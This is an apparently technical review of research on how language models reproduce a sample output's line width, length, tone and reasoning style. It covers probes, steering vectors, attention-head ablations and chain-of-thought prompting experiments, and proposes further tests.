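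To test whether the model uses this representation, they removed the dimensions that hold the count from an early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks, while its predictions of other tokens hardly changed. They then altered the count at the end of the "aluminum" example by calculating

new activity = original activity − average activity at 42 characters + average activity at *c* characters,

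where *c* is the count they wanted the model to register. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing the estimate of the characters left had a similar effect.

The researchers could also disrupt the count by changing the text. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the new line. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had a smaller effect.

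Copying still has a role in this mechanism, and a single head can both copy a separator and help time it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a boundary head can copy whatever separator the earlier lines used, such as a double line break or a vertical bar, while the comparison of counts determines when to use it.

They did not establish how the model combines the widths of several lines. The first line of the example has 49 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 53, so the limit could be anywhere from 49 to 52. Judging by that line alone, "aluminum" might have fitted, but the model gave the line break a probability of 79%. The model may use the longest line so far or an average of recent ones.

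If a sample output has lines of 50 characters, the same mechanism could plausibly give the reply lines of about 50 characters. But the experiments used continuous text, so they don't show whether the model would carry a width from a finished sample into a new reply. The sample's total length is harder to infer than its line width, because each line is another measurement of the width, while a single sample has only one total length.

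### Estimates of a whole response's length

Before writing a response, models also represent roughly how long it will be. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that simple probes could predict a response's length from the model's activations on the prompt. But a probe may be detecting something else that correlates with length. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives the example of a task in which longer inputs need longer answers. In that task, a probe that seems to detect a planned length may only be detecting the length of the input.

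A study from July 2026 compared such probes with simpler predictions. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions in natural language and on counting tasks. One probe predicted the total length from the end of the prompt, and another predicted the remaining length at each token of the response. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the average errors were:

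| When the prediction is made | Method | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Same guess for every response | 58.7 tokens |
| Before writing | Length and wording of the prompt | 50.5 tokens |
| Before writing | Probe | 42.3 tokens |
| During writing | Same guess at every token | 70.2 tokens |
| During writing | Countdown from the first probe's estimate | 44.0 tokens |
| During writing | Probe at every token | 36.6 tokens |

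Simple measures of the prompt's length and wording accounted for half of the first probe's advantage over a constant guess, and the rest came from information those measures did not capture. The probe could not have predicted length perfectly, because the model's responses to the same question varied in length. The median length of nine responses to a question differed from the length of a tenth by 34.8 tokens on average.

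Across all three models and every natural-language question set, the first probe's error was 57 to 88% of the error from a constant guess. The second probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 model-dataset combinations, so the estimate often improves as the model writes.

Merzouk and colleagues then steered Llama with the direction that the second probe had learned. Adding it at layer 24 at different strengths produced average response lengths from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. Steering was much less reliable at two earlier layers. They did not compare the direction with random ones or check whether the answers remained correct. They also caution that the model may not use this estimate when it is not steered.

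These results provide little evidence about long documents because the researchers excluded every response that reached 1,024 tokens. This removed 31 to 37.5% of Llama's responses for the dataset with the longest reasoning. Their prompts also contained no sample outputs, so the probes could not show whether a sample changes the estimate.

### When the prompt states a length

An instruction such as "use 50 words" gives the model a number that attention heads can use. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of models that shorten sentences under such instructions. Given the second layer's attention output, a small neural network could predict almost perfectly how many tokens the model had written. To determine when to stop, however, the model needs a target as well as a count of the text so far.

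They then looked for individual hidden units, the single numbers that make up a layer's output, that tracked this count in Llama-2-13B. They scored each unit by R², the share of the variation in the count that it could predict:

| What the prompt stated | R² of the best unit |
|---|---|
| No length | 0.11 |
| How many words to remove | 0.14 |
| Length of the original, words to keep and words to remove | 0.38 |

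Multiplying the most informative units by a negative number lengthened the summaries. In one example, multiplying ten units by −10 lengthened a summary from 7 words to 19, while a multiple of 10 shortened it to 6. Positive multiples did not shorten the summaries when the prompts were less specific. The method also failed in newer models in which several attention heads share keys and values, unless the researchers first trained the models further on the summaries. So the units were most useful when the prompt stated several exact numbers, which a sample output doesn't do.

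Having information about length is also not enough to control it. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final length of a response from Qwen2.5-7B's activations. At the first token, the probes could do this only from about layer 10 onwards, but at the last token they could already read the length at layer 2. Training several models to count the words in their own responses hardly improved how well they followed length instructions. Scores changed from 46.0 to 46.8 in one model and from 40.9 to 40.7 in another. The counting practice helped when the models were then rewarded for hitting the requested length. They scored an average of 3.93 points higher than models rewarded without it.

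A written count can compensate for a model's imprecise internal count of its output length. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports that models track their own length poorly, and its method regularly inserts the current count into the unfinished response. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes a prompt that makes the model write a number before each word, counting down to zero, and then stop. Both methods turn the count into tokens that attention heads can attend to. A sample with numbered words would do the same, but samples such as emails rarely have them.

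### From the sample's length to the reply's

To show that a sample's length affects the output through an internal estimate, a study would have to change the sample's length, find the resulting change in the estimate, and show that this change affects the output. No study seems to have done all three.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested something close to the last step. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five short examples of a task and replaced its activity at every token of the example outputs with average activity from another task. In one test, the examples showed how to write a word twice, and the replacement activity came from examples of capitalising a word. In 94% of cases, the model then capitalised the new word, giving an answer of one word instead of two. Activity at the sample outputs can therefore affect length, at least when it changes the whole task.

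Cheng and Zhang also argue that this activity specifies the exact number of output tokens. They took activity from the task "write the word twice" and inserted it into prompts that asked for two, three or four repetitions. The model wrote the word twice whenever the prompt asked for two repetitions, but never when it asked for three or four. However, a model unaffected by the inserted activity would also have written the word twice when asked for two repetitions. The insertion may have failed in the other prompts because the researchers replaced activity position by position, and outputs of different lengths would not have lined up. With only 15 cases for each comparison, these results are weak evidence that the activity encodes a length.

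A function vector is also unlikely to carry the length of a whole email, because a single vector rarely controlled the later parts of a multi-part answer. Results from Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a model might instead estimate the length at the start and revise that estimate as it writes.

The customer service emails could provide a more direct test. A researcher could write two samples with the same greeting, thanks and sign-off, but give the news in one sentence in the first and five in the second. If the replies differed in length, copied endings and the order of parts could not easily explain the difference. The researcher could then transfer only the estimate of response length from the run with the long sample to the run with the short one. If this made the reply longer, it would be evidence that the sample affects the reply's length through that estimate.

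The model may not need to estimate the total length of a long report. If it reproduces the sample's ten sections and keeps each about as long as its counterpart, the total will be about right. The ten sections would also provide ten measurements of a typical section's length, much as lines of text provide repeated measurements of their width. But the character counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku covered lines of up to 150 characters and became less precise as the count rose, while a 200-word section has more than 1,000 characters. Researchers have not yet shown that a model can measure a section this way.

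## How is the tone of a sample reproduced?

Some of a text's tone comes from particular tokens. Contractions, exclamation marks and stock openings such as "thanks for flagging this" make a reply sound informal, and a model can copy them like any other tokens. Formality, warmth and irony depend more on many small choices of wording, often between words that aren't in the sample.

If the sample contains "we'll", an induction head can promote the "'ll" once the reply reaches "we", but it doesn't make "don't" or "can't" more likely if neither is in the prompt. A representation of informal tone would make all three more likely. Copying alone should also reproduce exclamation marks only in places like those where the sample has them, such as after the thanks. Irony is harder to copy because it depends on a mismatch between the words and the situation. "Great news" is ironic in a sample about yet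 another delay, but the same words would be sincere in a reply about a charger that arrived early.

Formality can carry over without any shared words. The reply to Daniel could give the news in either of these ways:

> A new charger ships Friday.

> Dispatch of a substitute charger is anticipated by Friday.

Only the first version matches the sample's brisk tone, but neither version shares a word with the sample. Both take "charger" and "Friday" from the worker's request. A head that copies tokens from the sample therefore can't favour "ships" over "dispatch". If the first version became more common after a brisk sample than after a formal one, and neither sample shared words with either version, something other than token-level copying would have to explain the difference.

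### In-context vectors and style vectors

Early evidence that a vector can carry tone came from steering. Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou (2023) proposed in-context vectors. Their method runs a model on examples that differ in the wanted behaviour, computes a vector from the differences in its internal activity, and adds that vector at every layer. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested these vectors against function vectors in Llama 2-Chat 7B. Function vectors did better on precise tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities. In-context vectors did better at making toxic sentences harmless and at turning negative sentences positive. On the negative-to-positive task, function vectors pushed the model in the wrong direction.

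Function vectors depend on a few influential attention heads. Brumley and colleagues found such heads for capital cities, but even the 20 strongest heads did little to make sentences less toxic. The researchers suggest that broad behaviours depend on more than a few heads. The measure of a head's influence may also suit tone poorly, because it scores a specific answer and a polite sentence can begin in many ways. In-context vectors were unreliable too. Different sets of examples of the same size produced vectors with very different effects on sentiment, so the effect of a vector from a single sample output could be even harder to predict.

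In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) made a vector for each style by subtracting the model's average activity on texts in the other styles from its average on texts in that style. They then added a multiple of the vector to layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B. On 49 questions that left room for opinion, vectors for sentiment and for emotions such as joy and anger moved the answers towards the intended style, according to automatic classifiers. On 50 factual questions, the vectors had almost no effect. A vector from Shakespearean texts made the model define happiness as a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow".

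The vectors also picked up topics. The vector for positive sentiment came from restaurant reviews, and when the researchers used it to steer an answer about a typical family's day in 1980, the answer focused on breakfast, lunch and dinner. A vector from the reply to Marisa might similarly encode the topic of refunds as well as friendliness.

Konen and colleagues assumed that a model internally adapts to the style of the text it reads. They found that probes could distinguish positive from negative reviews almost perfectly in the layers they steered, but they didn't test whether the model uses this information when it writes.

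### An author's style from three texts

In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (October 2026), Popp, Liu and colleagues tried to separate style from topic. They had Qwen3-4B write the abstract of a scientific paper from an outline, in the style of the paper's author, with three of the author's other abstracts as examples.

To keep topic out of the steering vector, the researchers also had the model write its own abstract for each example paper, without any information about the author. They then calculated

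author vector = average over the three papers of (activity on the author's abstract − activity on the model's abstract).

Both abstracts describe the same paper, so most of the topic should cancel out. In a preliminary test, these vectors scored 36% on style, compared with 34% for the contrast Konen and colleagues used.

This method requires outlines of the example papers, so the researchers trained two networks that need only the three abstracts. One predicts a steering vector for each layer. The other predicts adapter weights, small additions to the model's own weights whose effect varies with the text the model is processing. With either network, the abstracts never enter the writing model's prompt, so it can't copy tokens from them. The vectors or weights could still make an author's typical words more likely.

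The style score is the share of abstracts that a classifier attributed to the right author. The quality score is how often another language model preferred the generated abstract to the author's real one. Both networks had trained on the 203 familiar authors but not on the 328 new ones.

| Method | Style, familiar authors | Quality, familiar authors | Style, new authors | Quality, new authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
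| No information about the author | 31.0% | 97.9% | 22.9% | 97.4% |
| Three abstracts in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% | 18.3% | 90.2% |
| Three abstracts in the prompt, after fine-tuning | 49.8% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| Calculated steering vector | 34.5% | 94.3% | 26.2% | 95.1% |
| Predicted steering vectors | 35.0% | 89.6% | 28.4% | 87.5% |
| Predicted adapter weights | 36.5% | 91.3% | 31.4% | 95.5% |
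| The author's real abstract | 53.2% | – | 41.5% | – |

The classifier recognises topics as well as style, so abstracts written without any information about the author still scored 31.0%. The calculated vectors raised that score by only 3.5 points, or about seven of the 203 abstracts. Fine-tuning raised it far more but made the abstracts repetitive, and the judge seldom preferred them.

Putting the three abstracts in the prompt lowered the style score for both groups of authors. Popp and colleagues suggest that the instruction to imitate the style may have made the model's writing more generic. Sample outputs can therefore fail to convey an author's style at all, at least with a small model and a genre with strict conventions. A brisk email and a formal one differ much more than two researchers' abstracts do, so the result provides little evidence about larger differences in tone.

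The contrast removes most of the topic, but it keeps whatever distinguishes human abstracts in general from the model's own. The researchers acknowledge that their gains could come from a general shift towards human writing. Steering with another author's vector could test this. If the classifier still chose the original author just as often, the vectors would not be carrying individual style.

### Steering reviews with the outputs of attention heads

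Yang and colleagues, who distinguished task-learning heads from task-recognition heads, tested which kind is more useful for steering generated text. They asked models for a positive or negative film review of at most 30 words. They used prompts with eight example reviews to build a vector from each kind of head, in the same way as a function vector. They then added each vector halfway through the model's layers on a prompt without examples.

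ChatGPT-4o rated the reviews out of ten. Steering with vectors from task-learning heads improved the reviews more than steering with vectors from task-recognition heads or random heads. This held in most of the six models, but in Yi-34B steering made the reviews worse. The advantage also appeared when the examples were human-written book reviews with labels such as "captivating" and "anticlimactic".

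These ratings are only a rough proxy for tone. They cover coherence and whether the review has the requested sentiment, and the researchers had selected the heads using the words "positive" and "negative". In two Qwen models, reviews scored lower when the prompt included examples. These reviews were coherent and matched the examples' style, but some had the wrong sentiment. A review that imitates its samples' tone well can therefore receive a lower rating.

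### Producing a tone and using a representation of it

Steering shows that a vector can produce a tone, but the model may not rely on that vector when it reads a sample. For example, the vector may work through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this risk for patches along a chosen direction.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) illustrates the problem with a toy network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. An input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3. Only the third number carries the input to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0.

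Suppose a researcher patches only the direction in which the first two numbers rise together, using a run with an input of 5. The sum of those two numbers has to rise from 3 to 5, so the patch adds 1 to each and the state becomes (4, 1, 3). The output is now 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But the third number hasn't changed, so the whole effect came through the second number, which the network doesn't normally use.

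A vector made from average differences would avoid this problem in the toy network, because changing the input moves the state only along (1, 0, 1). A vector that a network has learned to predict isn't restricted to that direction. In a real model, even a natural direction may have unusual effects if researchers add far more of it than a prompt would, as Shih and colleagues did with function vectors.

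Different vectors can also appear to work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2026) used two methods to extract vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment and two other traits. The two vectors for a trait had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. Yet when the two vectors for a trait were used to steer text, the average scores for that trait differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. This compares the vectors only with each other, so two vectors that barely changed the text would also look equivalent.

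Popp and colleagues likewise found that their calculated and predicted vectors were almost perpendicular, although their style scores for familiar authors differed by only one abstract. This evidence is also limited, since each method gained only seven or eight abstracts over the baseline. If several directions work equally well, we can't tell from successful steering which one a sample normally affects.

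There is some evidence that examples and steering have related effects. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked models whether they would say certain statements, after up to 128 examples of answers from a persona such as a narcissist. They modelled the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona as

starting value + effect of the examples + effect of steering.

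With invented numbers, a starting value of −3 gives a probability of about 5%. Examples that add 2 raise it to 27%, and steering that adds another 2 raises it to 73%. The fitted model predicted Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that examples and steering both change the weight the model gives to the same underlying concept. But two separate mechanisms that each added to the answer's logit would produce the same sum. The answers were also only "yes" or "no", so they are weak evidence about tone in longer text.

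### Tone in a model's own activity

Measuring a model without steering it gives better evidence about normal use. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. They then gave the model eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the emotion expected in the reply, such as an angry complaint that calls for a calm answer.

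The vectors' activity at the colon just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with their average activity over the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with only 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message. The model therefore seems to represent the emotion of its own reply before it starts writing. However, both measurements come from the same vectors, and the correlation doesn't show that activity at the colon caused the reply's tone. None of the prompts contained a sample output. A further experiment could add a cheerful or solemn sample and test whether activity at the colon changes.

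Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that stayed active throughout a conversation. The vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, though the model could retrieve earlier emotions through attention. If the tone of a sample works the same way, a model writing a long report would have to retrieve that tone repeatedly, either from the sample or from its own earlier paragraphs.

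### An ablation that would test normal use

A direct test would begin with two samples that have the same facts, length and layout, one brisk and one formal. The researcher would first check that the replies differ in tone even in sentences that share no words with either sample. The next step would be to find the direction v that best separates the model's activity after the two samples, scaled to length 1. With a sample still in the prompt, the researcher would then remove the difference along v at every token of the reply:

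new activity = activity − (activity · v)v + mv,

where m is the average of activity · v over both samples. This keeps the change at a natural size.

If removing the direction v made the replies lose their difference in tone but keep their facts and copied sign-offs, the model must have been relying on v. Changes of the same size along random directions should have little effect. Removing token induction heads should instead disrupt copied phrases but leave the tone of newly chosen words mostly intact. If the difference in tone remained after removing v, the result would be less clear, because other directions or backup components might carry the tone.

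No study appears to have run this ablation. In the closest one, *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.2-3B to respond with one of six emotions, then disabled the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to the emotion's direction in the model's activity. Disabling two to four neurons per layer sharply weakened that internal signal, and disabling up to 128 weakened it only a little more. The pattern was similar for attention heads. But the emotion came from an instruction rather than a sample, and they measured the effect on the internal signal, not on the emotion in the text.

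## Where does imitation of a sample's reasoning style come from?

A sample output can include the reasoning behind its answer. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, either with worked examples or with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step".

Suppose the support worker also wants help with stock counts. The sample question says that a shop had 12 chargers, sold 5 and received 8, and asks how many it has now. The worked answer is:

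> First, subtract the chargers it sold: 12 − 5 = 7. Then add the delivery: 7 + 8 = 15. So the answer is 15.

The new question is about a warehouse that had 30 cables, shipped 9 and got 4 back. The model writes:

> First, subtract the cables it shipped: 30 − 9 = 21. Then add the returns: 21 + 4 = 25. So the answer is 25.

The reply resembles the sample in four ways, and token-level copying could contribute something different to each:

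| Feature | In the sample | What copying could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives | "First", "Then", "So" | The words themselves |
| Layout | One operation per sentence, with the equation after a colon | Colons, equals signs and "So the answer is" |
| Method | Apply each change in the order it happened | Words such as "subtract" and "add" |
| Valid inference | Each step fits the question, and the sums are correct | Numbers from the question or from an earlier step |

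A reply can share some of these features without the others. The model could have combined the changes first (4 − 9 = −5, then 30 − 5 = 25), which would keep the connectives and layout but change the method. If it had written "30 − 9 = 22", it would have kept everything except the valid inference. The numbers 21 and 25 appear in neither the sample nor the question, so if each number is one token, a pure copying head can't make 21 more likely than 22 in the first step. Once 21 appears there, the head can copy it into the second step.

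### Altering the reasoning in the examples

An early way to separate these features was to damage one part of the worked examples and see whether the model still solved new problems. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, did this with three models of the time, mainly Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the results were:

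| Reasoning in the examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None, only answers | 10.1% |
| Original reasoning | 27.4% |
| Greek letters instead of numbers | 25.7% |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4% |
| Unusual word order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.2% |
| No equations | 21.5% |
| People and objects that differ from those in the question | 16.6% |
| Equations only | 10.0% |

Wrong equations in the examples lowered accuracy by only 3 percentage points, so the model did not depend on the examples for correct arithmetic. The examples with Greek letters contained no arithmetic, yet they helped almost as much as the originals. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the steps mainly show the model which items to reproduce in its answer, and do less to teach it how to solve the problem.

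These scores measure accuracy rather than style, but the printed outputs also show some imitation of style. One problem says that a crocodile grows 8 inches in 4 years and asks how much it will grow in 13 years. After ordinary worked examples, the model found the yearly growth of 2 inches and multiplied it by 13. After examples with only equations, it copied their bare layout and wrote "8 * 13 = 104", leaving out the division by 4 needed to find the yearly growth.

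Imitating word order could also harm accuracy. In another task, the model had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, and the examples first stated which sport the athlete plays. When the researchers inverted the word order of these statements, the model wrote sentences such as "A baseball player Bryce Harper is". Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.3%, slightly below the 71.1% the model reached with no reasoning in the examples. The new order probably made the sport harder to recall, because the athlete's name no longer came directly before it.

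On this task, too, errors in the examples hurt performance. Examples that assigned activities to the wrong sport lowered accuracy to 46.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. False facts in a sample can therefore carry over into a model's output even when false sums do not.

### Words from the sample and words from the question

In *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2024) compared the words in a model's reasoning with those in the examples and the question. They counted matches in four categories: time words such as "first" and "so", action words and signs such as "add" and "+", words for people and places, and numbers. They tested three Gemma 2 models and Llama 2 13B, with four worked examples per prompt and 50 questions from each dataset.

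They also put examples of one type of task before a question of another type, such as worked mathematics problems before a question about coin flips. The outputs then shared time words most often with the examples and numbers most often with the question. Similarly, the reply about cables shares "First" and "Then" with the sample and 30, 9 and 4 with the question.

Words like "so" are weak evidence of copying, though, because a model explaining a calculation would often use them without a sample. The token probabilities are also slight evidence that the sample did not strongly determine the connectives. In seven of eight datasets, "So" was among the ten tokens that most often stood out for their low probability. Yang and colleagues suggest that such words have many substitutes. If copying heads had strongly promoted "So", its probability should have been higher, although very common words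 are likely to appear on such a list anyway.

The models usually kept the general form of a worked answer even when the examples came from another task. But the measure of imitation was loose, and a response could pass without following the sample's steps. It only had to use items from the question, introduce new ones and end with a phrase such as "the answer is". For coin flips, using more than four verbs such as "is" and "flips" counted as introducing new items.

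### What stronger models take from worked examples

For stronger models, worked examples most clearly affect the form of the answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models, including Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion. The test problems came from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

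Researchers found a flaw in the usual scoring of GSM8K. The scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer, so it often picked the wrong number when models followed the instruction to put their answer in a box. Worked examples raised the score by getting the models to end their responses in a form the program could parse. When the researchers scored the boxed number instead, the models did best without examples.

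The flawed program gives a rough measure of how well the examples control the format. Cheng and colleagues replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" and scored the responses with this program. Scores fell when they masked the questions, and fell further when they masked the solutions but kept "So the answer is". When they masked that phrase too, scores returned to the level without examples. An induction head could copy this phrase token by token. But function vectors can also carry an answer's format, as the experiment with multiple-choice brackets showed, so the result doesn't identify the mechanism.

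Using the corrected scoring, the researchers compared seven ways of choosing eight worked examples. For strong models, adding examples rarely gave better results than the instruction alone, and the few gains were around 0.2%. Older or smaller models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did improve with examples. The researchers suggest that these models need the examples to supply intermediate steps that stronger models can already produce.

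The Qwen2.5 models did not pick up self-reflection from better examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to check and revise its own reasoning. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX", or shuffling all the words, made little difference to accuracy in most settings, especially for the largest model.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the content of the examples. They also report that the models paid little attention to the examples, though their main illustration shows only one attention head on one problem. The small sets of function-vector heads show that a few heads can have a large effect even when most attention goes elsewhere.

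One of their results suggests that the examples still affected the reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 of the same problems wrong both times. The model always chose the most probable token, so chance in sampling can't explain the difference. A model that completely ignored the examples would have made the same errors, though any extra text might have changed some tokens where the choice was close. The evidence is stronger for the narrower conclusion that the content of the steps no longer improved overall accuracy.

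### Models trained to reason

Reasoning-trained models already write long reasoning before they answer, so a worked example competes with the style they learned in training. Two studies from 2025 reach conflicting conclusions about whether worked examples help these models.

In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of math problems. Five of the models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its outputs. Adding worked examples or the instruction "Let's think step by step" improved accuracy in 72% of cases.

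The examples also seemed to change the style. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the largest model wrote an average of 414 reflections (statements such as "Wait, ...") per problem without examples. With five worked examples, the average fell below 3, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 43.3%.

Imitation is only one possible reason for this change. On the harder datasets, the instruction alone reduced reflection even more than the examples did, though it gave the model no reasoning to imitate. The larger model's starting accuracy is also oddly low, since a distilled model with only 8 billion parameters scored 36.7% on the same problems. The larger model reflected hundreds of times per problem, which suggests that it often got stuck in a loop, so almost any prompt change that broke the loop might have helped. The smaller model's accuracy fell to 23.3% with worked examples.

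Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, found that worked examples lowered accuracy in all five reasoning-trained models they tested. The examples were long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to the questions most similar to the new one. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. Two of the models had trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so the style of the examples was not new to them.

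The researchers give two reasons for the drop. The models sometimes treated a similar problem as the same one and copied its steps almost word for word, and sometimes they failed to apply a useful method. The researchers cite individual cases but do not count how often each failure occurred.

In Wang and colleagues' main case of copying, both problems involved the digits 1 to 8. The sample split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. The new problem was about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit once, although Wang and colleagues call it a misapplied shortcut. The digits add up to 36, and for the number to be divisible by 11, the two sums must be equal or differ by a multiple of 11. Four different digits from this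 set add up to between 10 and 26, so the sums differ by at most 16. They can't differ by 11 because their total is even, so they must be equal. The case may still show that the model reused a step from the sample.

In the other case, the sample listed every pair of neighbours to turn an abstract rule into specific forbidden pairs. The new problem forbade choosing any chair whose two neighbours were also chosen. The model took a rule that resembled the sample's and wrongly forbade any two neighbouring chairs. Listing the combinations, as the sample had, would have helped, but the model did not do this.

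A model can reuse a sample's method without copying its wording. Wang and colleagues had models compare a sample problem with a new one in writing, list strategies that might transfer, and then solve the new problem without seeing the sample's reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored 48% on AIME 2025 this way, compared with 34% when it answered directly. In the final stage, attention heads could copy from the written strategies but not from the sample. The extra stages also gave the model more opportunity to work on the problem, which may explain some of the improvement.

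The studies probably disagree partly because they used different examples. Long solutions to similar problems contain more passages that match what the model is writing, which gives it more chances to copy what came next, even where the next step should differ. The models in both studies are also much weaker than the best reasoning models of late 2026, which may be better at using a sample's method or at keeping to their own.

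### Heads that reuse and extend a step

Behaviour alone can't show whether copying heads produce the style. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, removed induction heads while models solved mathematics problems after ten worked examples. They also made new versions of 12 GSM8K problems, with random numbers and with names and objects replaced by strings such as "$#". The table shows accuracy after they removed 250 heads, about 5% of the total in each model:

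| Model and problems | Intact | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B, altered | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B, original | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B, altered | 96% | 51% | 94% |

Worked reasoning clearly depended on these heads, though removing up to 150 of them lowered Llama 3's accuracy on the original problems by at most 3 percentage points. Song and colleagues suggest that the models need to copy intermediate results into later calculations. In the reply about cables, the second step has to reuse the 21 from the first. Without these heads, the model might get the answer wrong even if it still wrote "First", "Then" and "So" in the right places.

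The accuracy scores can't distinguish this from a failure to follow the examples' format. The researchers also did not spare heads important for function vectors, so some of the damage may have come from losing task information.

Removing a head can also have large effects for unrelated reasons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which removing one randomly chosen early head from a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 45 percentage points. Removing either of two other random heads changed accuracy by less than 2 points. The researchers had not checked whether the model reasoned worse or merely stopped producing readable answers. Song and colleagues averaged over five random sets of heads, which makes such a fluke less likely, but they did not separate reasoning errors from formatting errors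 either.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested Qwen and Gemma models on retrieving and counting items in long texts. Some attention heads retrieve particular items while the model generates its reasoning. Disabling enough of these heads made the models worse at finding the next item than disabling random heads from the same layers did. These heads help supply the content of the next step, but the tasks did not test imitation of a worked example.

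A study of very small models shows how attention heads can support a chain of steps without determining what each step calculates. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. One task was to read a list of zeros and ones and write, after each item, whether the total so far was even (0) or odd (1). For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct output is 1, 1, 0, 1. To write the third result, the model works as follows:

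1. The first head attends to a marker at the end of the input, which lets the model work out that it needs the third input next.
2. The second head attends to the third input, which is 1.
3. A multi-layer perceptron combines it with the previous result, also 1, and produces 0.

The previous result is available because it is the current token. Together, the two heads form what the researchers call an iteration head. When the researchers blocked either head's attention to the position it needed, accuracy fell nearly to chance. When they forced the heads to attend only to the right positions, accuracy stayed perfect.

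The attention pattern was also reusable. The researchers first trained a model to copy its input, then retrained only the second layer's multi-layer perceptron on the odd-or-even task, and the model reached 100% accuracy. In these models, the mechanism that moves from step to step was therefore separate from the calculation inside each step. A worked example might likewise influence the sequence of steps while the model does the arithmetic with knowledge from training. But these models did not need a sample to produce the steps. Cabannes and colleagues distinguish the reasoning patterns they studied, which are learned in training, from in-context learning, which reproduces patterns from the prompt.

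### Vectors for worked reasoning

If a task-level representation carries the reasoning style, a vector taken from worked examples should make a model reason in that style even when the examples aren't in the prompt. Kwon and colleagues came close to testing this when they computed final-layer corrections from worked mathematics examples. But they measured only accuracy, not whether the solutions had the examples' connectives or layout.

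*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) studies two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Both learned in training to write long reasoning before they answer, so a steering vector that changes how they reason could be acting on a habit from training. It would take a further experiment to show that a sample in the prompt affects the same vector.

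Yang, Zhao and Li also measured neuron activity and found that worked examples activated a wider range of neurons in the final layers than examples with only answers. They take this as a sign that the model retrieves more knowledge. But worked examples lead to longer and more varied outputs, which could explain the wider activity, so the result doesn't show that these neurons represent style.

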